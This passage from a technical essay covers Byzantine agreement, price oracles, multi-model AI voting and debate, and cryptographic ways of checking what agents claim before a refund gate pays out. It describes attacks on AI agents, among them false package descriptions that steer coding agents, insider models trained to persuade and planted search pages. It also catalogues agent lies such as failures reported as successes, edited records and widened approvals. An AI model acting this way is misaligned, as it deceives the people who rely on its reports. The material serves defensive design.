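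None of these requirements refers to the world outside the group. In the theorems, a member is honest if it follows the protocol, so an honest member can still have a broken thermometer and report the wrong temperature. An external test is a calculation, and an approval forged with Alice's key passes it.

A better protocol can't close this gap. Suppose a token is worth $1,000 on Monday and $500 on Tuesday, but the members receive the same readings and messages on both days. A deterministic protocol gives the same answer both days, so it is wrong on at least one of them. Randomizing doesn't help, because each answer would have the same probability on both days. Ruth had the same difficulty when she couldn't tell which of the other two was lying.

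In 1982, Lamport and colleagues wrote that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can only ensure that all the computers use the same value. For important inputs, they recommended several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. The agreed value is true only if the inputs are true or the test checks the right thing.

### Seven price reports

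Suppose a lending contract uses the median of the prices that seven reporters give for a token worth about $1,000. Five reporters are honest, but their prices differ slightly because they check different markets at slightly different times. The other two report $5,000.

| Case | Reports, in order | Median | Range of honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false | $996, $998, $1,000, $1,001, $1,003, $5,000, $5,000 | $1,001 | $996–$1,003 |
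| Four false | $996, $998, $1,000, $5,000, $5,000, $5,000, $5,000 | $5,000 | $996–$1,000 |
| All honest, one poisoned source | $5,000 seven times | $5,000 | $5,000 only |

With two false reports, the median is a price that an honest reporter read. The liars can shift it a little (if both report $1 instead, the median is $998), but they can't push it outside the range of honest reports, however extreme their figures. The mean has no such limit, and with the original false reports it would have been about $2,143.

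The median would stay within the range of the honest reports even if a third report were false, because four of the seven would still be honest. In general, the median of 2*f* + 1 reports stays in that range if at most *f* are false. But this assumes that everyone who uses the median works from the same list of reports. If seven reporters have to agree on that list by exchanging unsigned messages, they can tolerate at most two liars.

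A single agent that collects the reports itself doesn't need an agreement protocol, because nobody else has to reach the same answer. It can ask 2*f* + 1 sources and take the median. If honest sources may be slow to reply, it can ask 3*f* + 1 and wait for the first 2*f* + 1 answers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer paid for order 81, the shop's refund agent could ask the same number of sources and follow the majority.

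Four liars among the seven reporters can set the median to any price they like. The Dolev–Strong protocol would still produce agreement, because it tolerates any number of faulty members. The three honest reporters would all hold the same seven signed reports and compute the same median of $5,000, which is five times the true price.

In the third case, all seven reporters follow the protocol, but they read the same market, and someone has manipulated its price. No reporter is faulty, so the case meets every threshold in the theorems. The result satisfies unanimity, lies within the honest range and passes any test that requires only seven valid signatures. In the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero's signers likewise followed their procedure but read from the same altered servers.

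The theorems take *f* as given, so designers have to estimate it by counting how many reports a single failure could falsify. If four of the seven reporters rent servers from the same company, an attacker who breaks into that company can control the median.

### Fewer reporters, if honest prices are close

In a network with no deadline for delivering messages, an oracle normally needs ten reporters to tolerate three liars. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that usually needs only seven, because honest reports of the same price tend to be close together.

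With seven reporters and three possible liars, an ordinary protocol can't wait for more than four reports, since the other three might never come. Three of the four could be false, and the median would be worthless. DORA instead waits for four reports that all lie within a set distance *d* of one another, which Chakka and colleagues call a coherent cluster. At least one of the four must be honest, so none of them can be further than *d* from an honest report. The result is the mean of the four, which must lie between:

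lowest honest report − *d* and highest honest report + *d*

In general, DORA needs *f* + 1 matching reports out of 2*f* + 1, so an honest majority is enough.

Chosen members called aggregators collect the reports, and at least four reporters must sign a cluster of reports before an aggregator posts it to a blockchain. Two aggregators may form different clusters, both with valid signatures. The reporters avoid a split by treating the first cluster on the blockchain as final. The blockchain's nodes must then agree on the order of entries, so part of the agreement problem has moved to them.

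The saving reduces accuracy. Suppose *d* is $10, the four honest reports are $996, $998, $1,000 and $1,001, and a dishonest aggregator works with the three liars. Reports of $5,000 would be too far from the honest ones to form a cluster with any of them, but if all three liars report $1,011, they can form one with the honest report of $1,001. The mean of that cluster is $1,008.50, which is $7.50 above the highest honest report. If *d* is $100, the liars can report $1,101 and raise the mean to $1,076.

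A small *d* limits this error but makes honest reports more likely to be too far apart to form a cluster. If the reporters don't see a result in time, DORA falls back on an ordinary protocol that needs 3*f* + 1 members and takes a median. With three liars, that protocol needs ten members, so Chakka and colleagues draw the seven reporters at random from a larger network in which fewer than a third of the members are faulty. The lower requirement therefore applies only to the small committee that handles routine rounds. The fallback is most likely when prices are moving fast, which is when a lending contract most needs a current price.

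A committee drawn at random from a few hundred members will very probably have an honest majority, but Chakka and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can see who is on the committee and then break into those members' machines.

To find out how often a cluster would form, Chakka and colleagues simulated seven reporters using bitcoin prices from seven exchanges between 11 October and 10 November 2022. This period included the collapse of FTX, one of the exchanges. Each reporter took the median price from five exchanges. Four reporters came within $25 of one another in 93% of rounds, and within $53 in 99%. Bitcoin had averaged about $19,605 in the days before the test, so a $53 margin is less than 0.3% of the price, which is tolerable for most loans. But with a round every minute, the other 1% of rounds would mean about 14 fallbacks a day.

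These figures probably overstate how well independent reporters would agree, because the exchanges often supplied no price. In one-minute rounds, Coinbase supplied a price less than 4% of the time and FTX about a quarter of the time, while OKCoin almost always did. On average, a reporter assigned five exchanges got prices from only two or three of them. Many reporters must have been using prices from the same few exchanges, which would bring their medians closer together whether or not the prices were right.

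Missing prices also weaken the protection against a dishonest exchange. The median of five sources tolerates two faulty ones, and Chakka and colleagues count an exchange that doesn't respond as faulty. By that definition, more than two of a reporter's five exchanges were faulty in an average round from missing prices alone. If only two exchanges reply and one of them reports a false price, the reporter can't tell which price is correct.

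## Can several AI models serve as independent witnesses?

A company that doubts one AI model's judgement can ask three models from different developers and take a vote. Voting works best if the models' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one model doesn't make the others any more likely to get the same question wrong. If three such models are each right 82% of the time, at least two of them will be right about 91% of the time:

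0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how close real models come to this figure. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and someone must later decide whether it did. Kota had AI models make that decision for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. All the questions had closed since May 2025, so the right answers were known.

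### Three models, one set of evidence

The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. For each question, every model received the same search results, up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market settled. Each model answered yes or no and rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

Individually, the models answered 81.24% to 82.42% of the questions correctly. A simple majority vote reached 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.43%. The weighted vote gave only 12 more correct answers than the best single model. Kota describes the gain as statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting systems only with each other and with a debating system.

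The subject of the question made far more difference than voting. The table below covers eight of the 16 subjects. "Best single model" means the model that did best in that subject, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject | Questions | Best single model | Weighted vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.2% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
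| Elections | 80 | 95.0% | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 79.6% |
| Politics | 311 | 76.2% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Economics | 21 | 57.1% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0% | 58.0% | 68.0% |

Sports results are easy to find and hard to misread. Questions about companies and cryptocurrencies often depended on thin or contradictory reports, or on a price at an exact time, which a general search engine seldom finds. Voting helped in politics, the largest subject, but hurt in elections because two models sometimes outvoted the one that was right. Figures for the smaller subjects are only rough, and the gap between 58% and 62% for companies amounts to just two questions.

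### What correlation does to a vote

The vote fell about eight points short of 91% because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors, *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. It ranged from 0.529 to 0.689 between pairs of Kota's models. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

A rough formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent models:

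*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from the way averaging reduces random error. The average of *n* independent answers has 1/*n* of the variance of a single answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the group is only as informative as a smaller group of independent members. Kota's three models had an average correlation of about 0.6, so together they carried about as much information as 1.4 independent models. Nine such models would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/*ρ*, or about 1.7.

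Using models from more companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same accuracy. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from two different companies.

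The formula also uses only the correlation between pairs, so it can miss failures shared by the whole group. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two groups of models can match in accuracy and pairwise correlation but differ in how often all their members fail at once, which no vote can correct. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

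### Why the models fail together

Some of the shared errors in Kota's experiment came from the shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that it hadn't happened.

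In both cases the three models were reading the same incomplete file, so more models wouldn't have helped, though separate searches might have. Checking the index's published values would have settled the second question without a vote.

Other errors came from how the models interpreted the evidence. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because none of the sources confirmed that a bill had become law. Kota classes this as a shared bias, although it is reasonable for a verifier to insist on proof of enactment.

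Different models can also make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Choosing models for their differences makes their majority answers somewhat more reliable. On all ten tests in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The gains were usually modest. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

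### Voting or debate

Kota had three models debate so that one with the right answer could correct the others. Each model saw the other two models' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. Accuracy was 76.11%, lower than any of the three models achieved alone. Of the 1,170 questions that both the debate and voting systems completed, voting was right and debate wrong on 117, while debate was right and voting wrong on 37.

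Kota's explanation is that confident models with wrong answers led the others to abandon right ones. But the models changed only 88 answers after reading one another's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two right answers.

Most of the shortfall existed before the debate began. In the debating system, the models agreed from the start on 1,002 questions and were right on 80.24% of them. In the voting system, they agreed on 978 and were right on 88.34%. The two systems used differently worded prompts for the initial answers, which may explain part of the gap. Kota's experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate itself does harm.

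*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test, which compared three copies of a model that debated with three copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote for two of the three models tested, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone.

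Batra and colleagues also applied the formula for effective numbers to questions on which the copies had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had no contact. Debate can therefore improve accuracy slightly while making agreement almost worthless as corroboration. The three models tested were small, with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

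Further evidence favours voting over debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of three AI judges reached 53.8% accuracy when they voted and 44.0% when they had to deliberate until they agreed. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities through debate. But a vote among nine separate answers from one model did about as well for the same computing budget.

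### Agents that never settle

A group of models may also fail to reach any decision. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent announced a number with a justification, read the other agents' announcements and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if it stopped within 50 rounds with every honest agent holding the same number, and if an honest agent had started with that number. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another.

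Even with no liar present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most of the failed runs ran out of time. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the better model that liars might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added actual liars, success fell further, but the groups still rarely settled on an invalid number.

A stalled group at least fails closed. These results may also not hold for stronger models. The experiments used only two small models, Qwen3-8B, which succeeded in 15.8% of runs, and Qwen3-14B, which succeeded in 67.4%.

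But designers have little reason to make models negotiate an agreement. If nobody lies, a short program can solve this task after one exchange of messages by having everyone adopt the lowest starting number. A designer can let the models supply the answers and use ordinary software to count them.

### Weak members and liars

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. Its groups of seven answered correctly with six "Byzantine" members, when the *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 threshold allows only two. But the six were weaker models answering as well as they could, not lying. One group, for example, put Llama 3 beside a single Llama 3.1. The researchers also hand-picked ten questions of each kind on which the stronger model tended to be right and the weaker one wrong.

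The method gives more weight to answers from confident models. When it estimated confidence from a model's internal activity, the group got all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions right. When the models stated their own confidence, the group got 90% to 100% of the maths questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions, depending on which models could communicate.

When every model in a group is honest, confidence can identify one competent model among weaker ones, but a dishonest model can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with one adversary in a group of seven. On 100 maths problems, Zheng's method cut the accuracy of the group's strong models from about 80% to between 41% and 50%.

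In Lee's method, each model scores the others' answers for itself, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. The strong models' accuracy stayed between 77% and 80% over six rounds. In a harder test, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on problems from a student mathematics competition. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 93% with Lee's method and to 10% with Zheng's.

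Three adversaries among seven is also more than the threshold allows, but the result doesn't contradict the theorem, because each honest model could solve the problems without help. In that test, the method limited the damage from listening to others, but the four honest models would have done even better by ignoring the other models.

The difference in tasks explains much of the contrast with Berdoz's results. In the number game, no starting number is more correct than another, so an agent can't work out by reasoning which one to choose, and the group fails unless every honest agent ends up with the same number. Zheng and Lee measured whether answers were correct, and a majority can be correct even if some members disagree. A maths solution also contains much of its own evidence, since another model can check the steps, whereas the claim that Alice approved a refund contains no evidence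 to check.

Lee's adversaries only repeated a weaker model's answers. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that one insider trained to persuade cut the accuracy of three honest debaters from 69% to 25%, or to 37% when they used Lee's filter. Training the honest models against such attacks restored their accuracy to about 69%.

### When to count the votes and when to ask a person

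In Kota's voting system, a two-to-one split was a useful warning that the majority's answer was unreliable. The majority was right on only 57.82% of the 211 split questions. It was no more accurate on high-confidence splits (56.52%) than on lower-confidence ones (58.18%).

Unanimous answers were right 97.87% of the time when the models' average confidence was above about 0.91, and 75.42% of the time when it was lower. The table shows the effect of applying three possible rules to the 1,189 questions.

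| Rule | Settled automatically | Wrong among those | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every majority | 1,189 | 203 | 0 |
| Accept unanimous answers | 978 | 114 | 211 |
| Accept unanimous, confident answers | 563 | 12 | 626 |

The models all agreed in more than half of the majority vote's errors, so sending only split votes to a person would miss those errors. The strictest rule catches nearly all the errors but leaves people to decide 53% of the questions. Its 97.87% result is probably optimistic for new questions, because Kota set the confidence cut-off at the median of the same data used to test it.

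Kota suggests letting the models answer that the evidence is insufficient. In the S&P 500 case, the models had detected that the sources contained only forecasts, but the instructions required a yes or no answer. With an option to abstain, the question might have gone to a person.

The experiment didn't test deliberate attempts to deceive the models. A trader with money on the outcome could plant false pages for the search engine to find, and if the forgery succeeded, the models would give the unanimous, confident answer that the strictest rule accepts. Kota acknowledges that all the models would receive the same false evidence.

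A vote among several models is good evidence only under fairly narrow conditions. The models must answer before they see one another's answers, and someone must have measured how often their unanimous answers are wrong on similar cases. If the facts are in doubt, rather than their interpretation, the models also need separate sources that the requester can't write to. A shop could reasonably use such a vote to decide whether a customer's description of a torn jacket fits its returns policy.

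When the models disagree, the shop should send the case to a person instead of following the majority. That person should probably look at the sources before the models' arguments. Kota cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

An action gate can use the vote in the same way. If the models disagree, the gate can block a refund until someone has reviewed it, but a unanimous yes shouldn't replace the requirement for a payment record and Alice's approval.

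## What evidence can an agent check for itself?

Before the shop refunds order 81, its gate must confirm that the customer paid, that nobody has returned the money, and that Alice approved. Different forms of evidence for such facts vary in how much a successful check shows and in whom the agent must still trust.

### Reading the system of record

The strongest evidence is the shop's own payment database, because it is the system of record, the database the shop treats as the authority on who has paid. The gate retrieves every row about order 81 in one query, and the result shows that there was a charge and that there has been no refund. The gate needs all the rows because any row left out could be a refund.

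Relying on the database means trusting whoever runs it, everyone who can write to it, and every program between the database and the gate. The shop can keep that list short by giving the gate its own read-only login and a direct connection.

Often the agent can't read the record. A bank won't show its records to a shop, and a shop won't let another company's agent search its payments. The requester then has to provide evidence, and the agent has to check it.

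### Proof that an entry is in a log

A log's operator can let outsiders check individual entries without showing them the rest, usually by using a Merkle tree, which is built on hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-size number, and nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data that give the same number.

Suppose the shop's log has four entries. Real hashes have up to 78 digits, so this example uses made-up ones with two.

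| Entry | Hash |
|---|---|
| 1. Charge of $80 on order 79 | 17 |
| 2. Refund of $15 on order 64 | 42 |
| 3. Charge of $120 on order 81 | 8 |
| 4. Charge of $35 on order 82 | 63 |

The operator joins the hashes in pairs until one number is left. To join *a* and *b* in this example, compute 3*a* + 7*b* and keep the last two digits:

- Entries 1 and 2: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45
- Entries 3 and 4: 3 × 8 + 7 × 63 = 465, which gives 65
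- Both pairs: 3 × 45 + 7 × 65 = 590, which gives 90

The last number is the root. The operator signs it together with the number of entries.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the requester presents the entry, its position and two numbers, 63 and 45. The agent hashes the entry and gets 8. It joins 8 with 63 to get 65, then joins 45 with 65 to get 90, which matches the signed root. The agent learns nothing about the other orders. If the requester changes the charge to $500, the entry's hash changes, say to 29. The same steps give 28 and 31 instead of 65 and 90, so the proof fails.

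A forger could easily beat this toy arithmetic by trying different entries until one fits. Real logs use a function called SHA-256, which makes that infeasible. Ghosh gives the standard formulas, in which ‖ means "followed by":

hash of an entry = SHA256(0 ‖ entry)

hash of a pair = SHA256(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The log's hash tree adds a 0 to each entry and a 1 to each pair of hashes before hashing them, which stops anyone from passing off a pair as an entry. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

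The proof establishes that the entry was in the log when the operator signed the root. The agent still has to trust the operator, who may have recorded something false or may show different logs to different people. Outside witnesses can guard against the second problem by countersigning a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen.

The proof can't show that an entry doesn't exist. The shop might have refunded order 81 a minute later, as entry 5, and the signature on the four-entry root would still be valid.

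Blockchains use the same structure. KelpDAO's bridge could have required a proof that the supposed message was in Unichain's ledger, and the altered servers could not have produced one that matched the true root. But the contract on Ethereum would then have depended on whoever supplied the root.

### Records signed by the service that acted

If the card company has already refunded the customer, it can sign a receipt. The agent checks the signature and whether the receipt is for the right order, amount and request. Ghosh describes a related design, Notarized Agents, in which the service an agent calls signs a receipt for each action.

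An agent that relies on a signed receipt is trusting the service that issued it and the service's key. This trust is usually reasonable, since a card company, for example, knows what it did and has no stake in the requester's story. A lone receipt is still weaker evidence than an entry in a log with witnesses, because a service could sign a false or backdated receipt without anyone else noticing.

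The signature must be one that outsiders can check. Some tools mark their receipts with a code that only holders of the tool's secret key can verify. Those holders can also forge the code, so it can't prove to an outsider that the tool issued the receipt. Most services don't sign receipts at all, which is a larger obstacle.

### Proofs of what a website sent

Suppose a customer says that an earlier refund never reached their bank account. The bank's website lists the account's transactions, but only the customer can log in. A screenshot is easy to fake, and the customer could also fake a recording of the encrypted connection. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, gives the browser and the server the same secret session keys, so the customer could use them to forge the bank's replies.

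Two research systems showed how to get around this without changing the website. *πCreds* (2026) explains that Town Crier fetches the page inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program it ran. To tie that statement to a particular connection, systems commonly include the connection's certificate in the statement, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes.

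The agent must then trust the chip's maker, the program that does the fetching, and the physical security of the machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their machines to defend against physical attacks.

*DECO* (2019) needs no special hardware. It relies on cryptography that the customer and a second party carry out together. *VET Your Agent* (2025) sets out how this kind of proof would work for AI agents:

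1. The client and a notary open the connection to the website together, and neither can complete it alone.
2. The website's reply arrives, and only the client can read it.
3. The notary signs a short number that fixes the content of the exchange, so the client can't change it later.
4. The client reveals selected parts of the reply, and the receiver checks them against the notary's signature.

Here the agent must also trust the notary. If the notary and the customer work together, they control both halves of the connection and can invent a reply.

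Letting the customer choose which parts of a page to reveal makes possible what *DECO* calls a context-integrity attack. A bank's page might contain the words "refund failed" because the customer typed them into a note on the account. If the customer revealed only those words, they would look like the bank's own report. *DECO* counters this by also checking where the revealed text sits in the page. The customer could still show one account when the refund went to another.

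*πCreds* uses the name zkTLS for *DECO* and the systems that extend it, and reports that several are in production. An agent doesn't need these systems if it can open the page itself, as it can with a courier's public tracking page.

### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, within what limits and until when. Two current formats are the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, now maintains, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The seller checks the signature, the limits, the expiry date and whether the agent presenting the mandate is the one named in it. The seller has to trust the user's key and whoever vouches for it, such as a card issuer or the platform that runs the agent.

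A mandate is good evidence of permission, but it contains almost nothing about the state of the world. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, note that an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading, or to pay from a wallet that no longer contains the money. They propose adding conditions to the mandate, such as the exchange being open, that an outside party must attest to when the agent acts.

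A mandate also does not cover the reasons behind a purchase. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had coding agents choose between two software packages. One package's description contained a false sentence about the other, for instance that the other's developers had stopped work on it. In the main experiment, the agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 cases. A valid signature on that package barely helped. The agent still chose it in 69 cases, and in half its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the false sentence. The user had asked for a package and got one, so a record of the user's authorisation would have shown no problem.

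Their remedy checks who owns the package, and so whether the publisher is entitled to make statements about it. Nobody has to find out whether the sentence is true. Used as a gate, this check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It can't catch a publisher who lies about their own package. A refund gate could apply the same rule by accepting statements about Alice's approval only from the approval system.

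### Messages that carry their own evidence

Ghosh's proof-carrying messages, published in October 2026, combine several of these kinds of evidence. The protocol is for an agent that receives a request from another agent and can't read the underlying records itself. It works like this:

1. The sending agent can't use its tools unobserved. Each call goes first to a separate service, the signer, which holds all the keys and decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.
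2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs a tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. The signer writes all of this into a log organised as a Merkle tree. The agent can't write to the log or change it.
4. When the agent sends a message, it picks the records that support its claims and attaches a Merkle proof for each. The signer adds the time and signs the whole message.
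5. The receiver checks the signatures, the proofs and the records against public keys it already has. It doesn't need to contact anyone.

Approvals follow stricter rules. An approval must begin with a named person agreeing to exact terms, and it lasts at most 24 hours. Alice's might allow refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If its terms allow the agent to pass it on, the next agent's version can only be narrower. A limit of $100 is acceptable, while a limit of $300 or no limit at all is not. Put formally, the set of requests that the new version permits must lie inside the set that the old one permits:

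permitted by the new version ⊆ permitted by the old version

The signer checks this before signing, and the receiver checks it again. Ghosh imitated a faulty signer by signing 11 improper approvals with the genuine key, and the receiver's check caught all of them.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The receiver gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is proven if a record that somebody other than the agent wrote shows exactly what the agent claims. It is unproven if there is no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the records show less than the claim. It is failed if the evidence contradicts it, doesn't concern it or doesn't pass the checks. For the refund, the verdicts work out as follows:

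| Claim | Proven | Unproven | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice approved up to $200 on order 81 | Linked records show her answer and what she was answering, and they cover this refund | The message contains no record of her answer | Someone else answered, or Alice approved something different |
| The refund tests passed | The executor ran this exact test command and recorded success | Only the agent reported success | The executor recorded a failure |
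| The sender fetched the order from the shop's server | A network monitor recorded a connection | The record shows only an attempt to connect | The records concern a different server |

The receiver must reject a message that contains a failed claim. If no claim failed but some are unproven, it marks the message as unproven and treats those claims as the sender's word. In Ghosh's demonstration, the receiver accepted a request with proof of Alice's approval. It marked the same request as unproven when it included an unsupported claim about the tests, and rejected the request when part of one record was changed.

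A middle verdict is useful because honest agents often lack evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 came out as unproven rather than failed. A system with only two verdicts would have had to believe them or treat them as lies.

Some of the rules exist because genuine records can mislead. A programmer can write a test command that reports success even when the tests fail, and an honest executor would record that success. The protocol therefore fails any claim that isn't about a single plain test command.

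Proving all three claims doesn't establish that the customer paid $120 or that nobody has refunded it, so the gate still has to read the payment database to check whether the shop owes the customer anything. The limit in Alice's approval wouldn't prevent a second refund, because it applies to each request separately and two requests for $120 within the hour would both fall under it.

### How the protocol did in its own test

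Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs of the software, 712 of which were false. The false messages included 16 kinds of lie, such as invented events, failures reported as successes, edited records, copies of old messages and approvals with their scope widened. The receiver rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. All ten cited outdated records, which Ghosh calls stale evidence.

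Ghosh also wrote models of what six existing protocols let a receiver check, and ran the same 712 lies through them.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted |
|---|---|
| A signed card that identifies the sending agent (A2A) | 712 |
| A signed message envelope (uAgents) | 702 |
| A signed web request, with a check for repeats (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Proof that the attached records are in a log (SCITT) | 550 |
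| A Mastercard Verifiable Intent mandate | 509 |
| An AP2 mandate | 504 |
| The AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 checks together | 365 |
| Ghosh's protocol | 10 |

Signatures did little to stop lies because the liar was the one signing. Log proofs caught forged records but let through true records unrelated to the claim. Even three existing checks together let through more than half the lies, because none requires a claim to match a record that someone other than the sender wrote.

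Checking a message took about a millisecond. A message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, and an honest sender had to wait about a second for the log to sign a new root.

These results deserve some caution because Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lies and built the benchmark. The first run accepted 23 of 687 lies. Some got through because two programs read the network address 127.0.0.1 as two different computers. Ghosh fixed the faults the test had exposed and then ran it again, so the final score is less informative about lies nobody has thought of yet.

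The comparison also favours the new protocol. Ghosh built the six models from the protocols' published specifications instead of running the real software, and 450 of the lies were about tests, servers or files, which payment mandates were never meant to cover. An independent test would probably confirm that a signature doesn't make its signer honest, but it might not reproduce the exact gap between 10 and 504.

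Ghosh reports that the protocol missed both targets set beforehand, which were to let no lie through and to prove at least 99% of properly supported honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. The other two failed because the server answered "page not found", which the log recorded as an error even though the agent had reached the server.

### Stale, missing and forged records

A receiver can guard against stale evidence by refusing records older than a set limit. It should judge the age by the oldest record attached, because a sender can always add a newer one. It can also refuse evidence from before the last relevant change, such as a test run before a programmer changed the refund code. Approvals can go stale too, because the current version has no way to withdraw one. If Alice changes her mind after ten minutes, her approval remains valid for the rest of the hour.

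The sender can also leave things out. Ghosh has designed a remedy for a later version, in which the sender must attach every record from the claimed event up to the moment of sending. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so the receiver could detect a gap. The receiver would also see any test failure that came after the cited pass. Each extra record adds about a kilobyte. But the chain covers only one session of one agent. If another agent refunded order 81, that refund would be in a different chain.

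A compromised signer is the worst case. The same key signs messages, approvals and the log's roots, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Witnesses would make a false root harder to pass off, but they don't countersign messages or approvals. Once the receiver learns of the theft, it can stop accepting the key and must treat everything it has accepted since the theft as unverified. Ghosh recommends running the signer on a separate machine or under separate control, and lists a dedicated key for messages and approvals as work for the next version.

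### Checking again at the moment of payment

A gate can reduce the problem of stale evidence by checking again just before it pays. Suppose something relevant happens to an order like number 81 once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that evidence has gone out of date after *t* hours is:

1 − *e*^(−*t*/10)

That is 91% after a day, 9.5% after an hour and about 0.003% after a second. Borthwick and Msebenzi's proposal accounts for this by requiring whoever issues the mandate to set a maximum age for each attestation. There is no default, because the right limit depends on the decision. An hour may be fine for a delivery address but is far too long for the price of a volatile token.

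The calculation assumes that changes come at random, but an attacker can choose when to make one. A customer could send the same refund request to two of the shop's agents at once. Both agents would read the database, find no earlier refund, and pay. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a similar example with a budget of $100,000. One agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but if both agents act at the same time, they spend $105,000.

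Even a fast check has to be combined with the change into a single step that nothing can interrupt. Most databases can do this by locking the rows for order 81 while the gate confirms that there is no refund and records one. The second request has to wait, and the gate then finds the first refund when it checks again. Sterling's design gets the same effect by letting agents only propose changes, which a single program with access to the whole state decides on one at a time.

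Smart contracts have this property because the check and the payment belong to the same transaction. But the shop pays through a card company, whose systems the shop's database can't lock. So the gate should record the refund as pending before it pays, and give the card company a unique number for the request. If the connection drops and the gate tries again, the card company can recognise the number and avoid paying twice.

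### Where the gate sits

The action gate belongs between the language model and the tool that moves the money. For the refund, the sequence is:

1. The model reads the customer's message and proposes an action in fixed fields, such as order 81 and $120.
2. The gate, an ordinary program, looks up the charge, any earlier refunds and Alice's approval, using its own login.
3. If every condition holds, the gate records the refund and instructs the card company. Only the gate has the password for that.
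4. The model receives the result and writes the reply.

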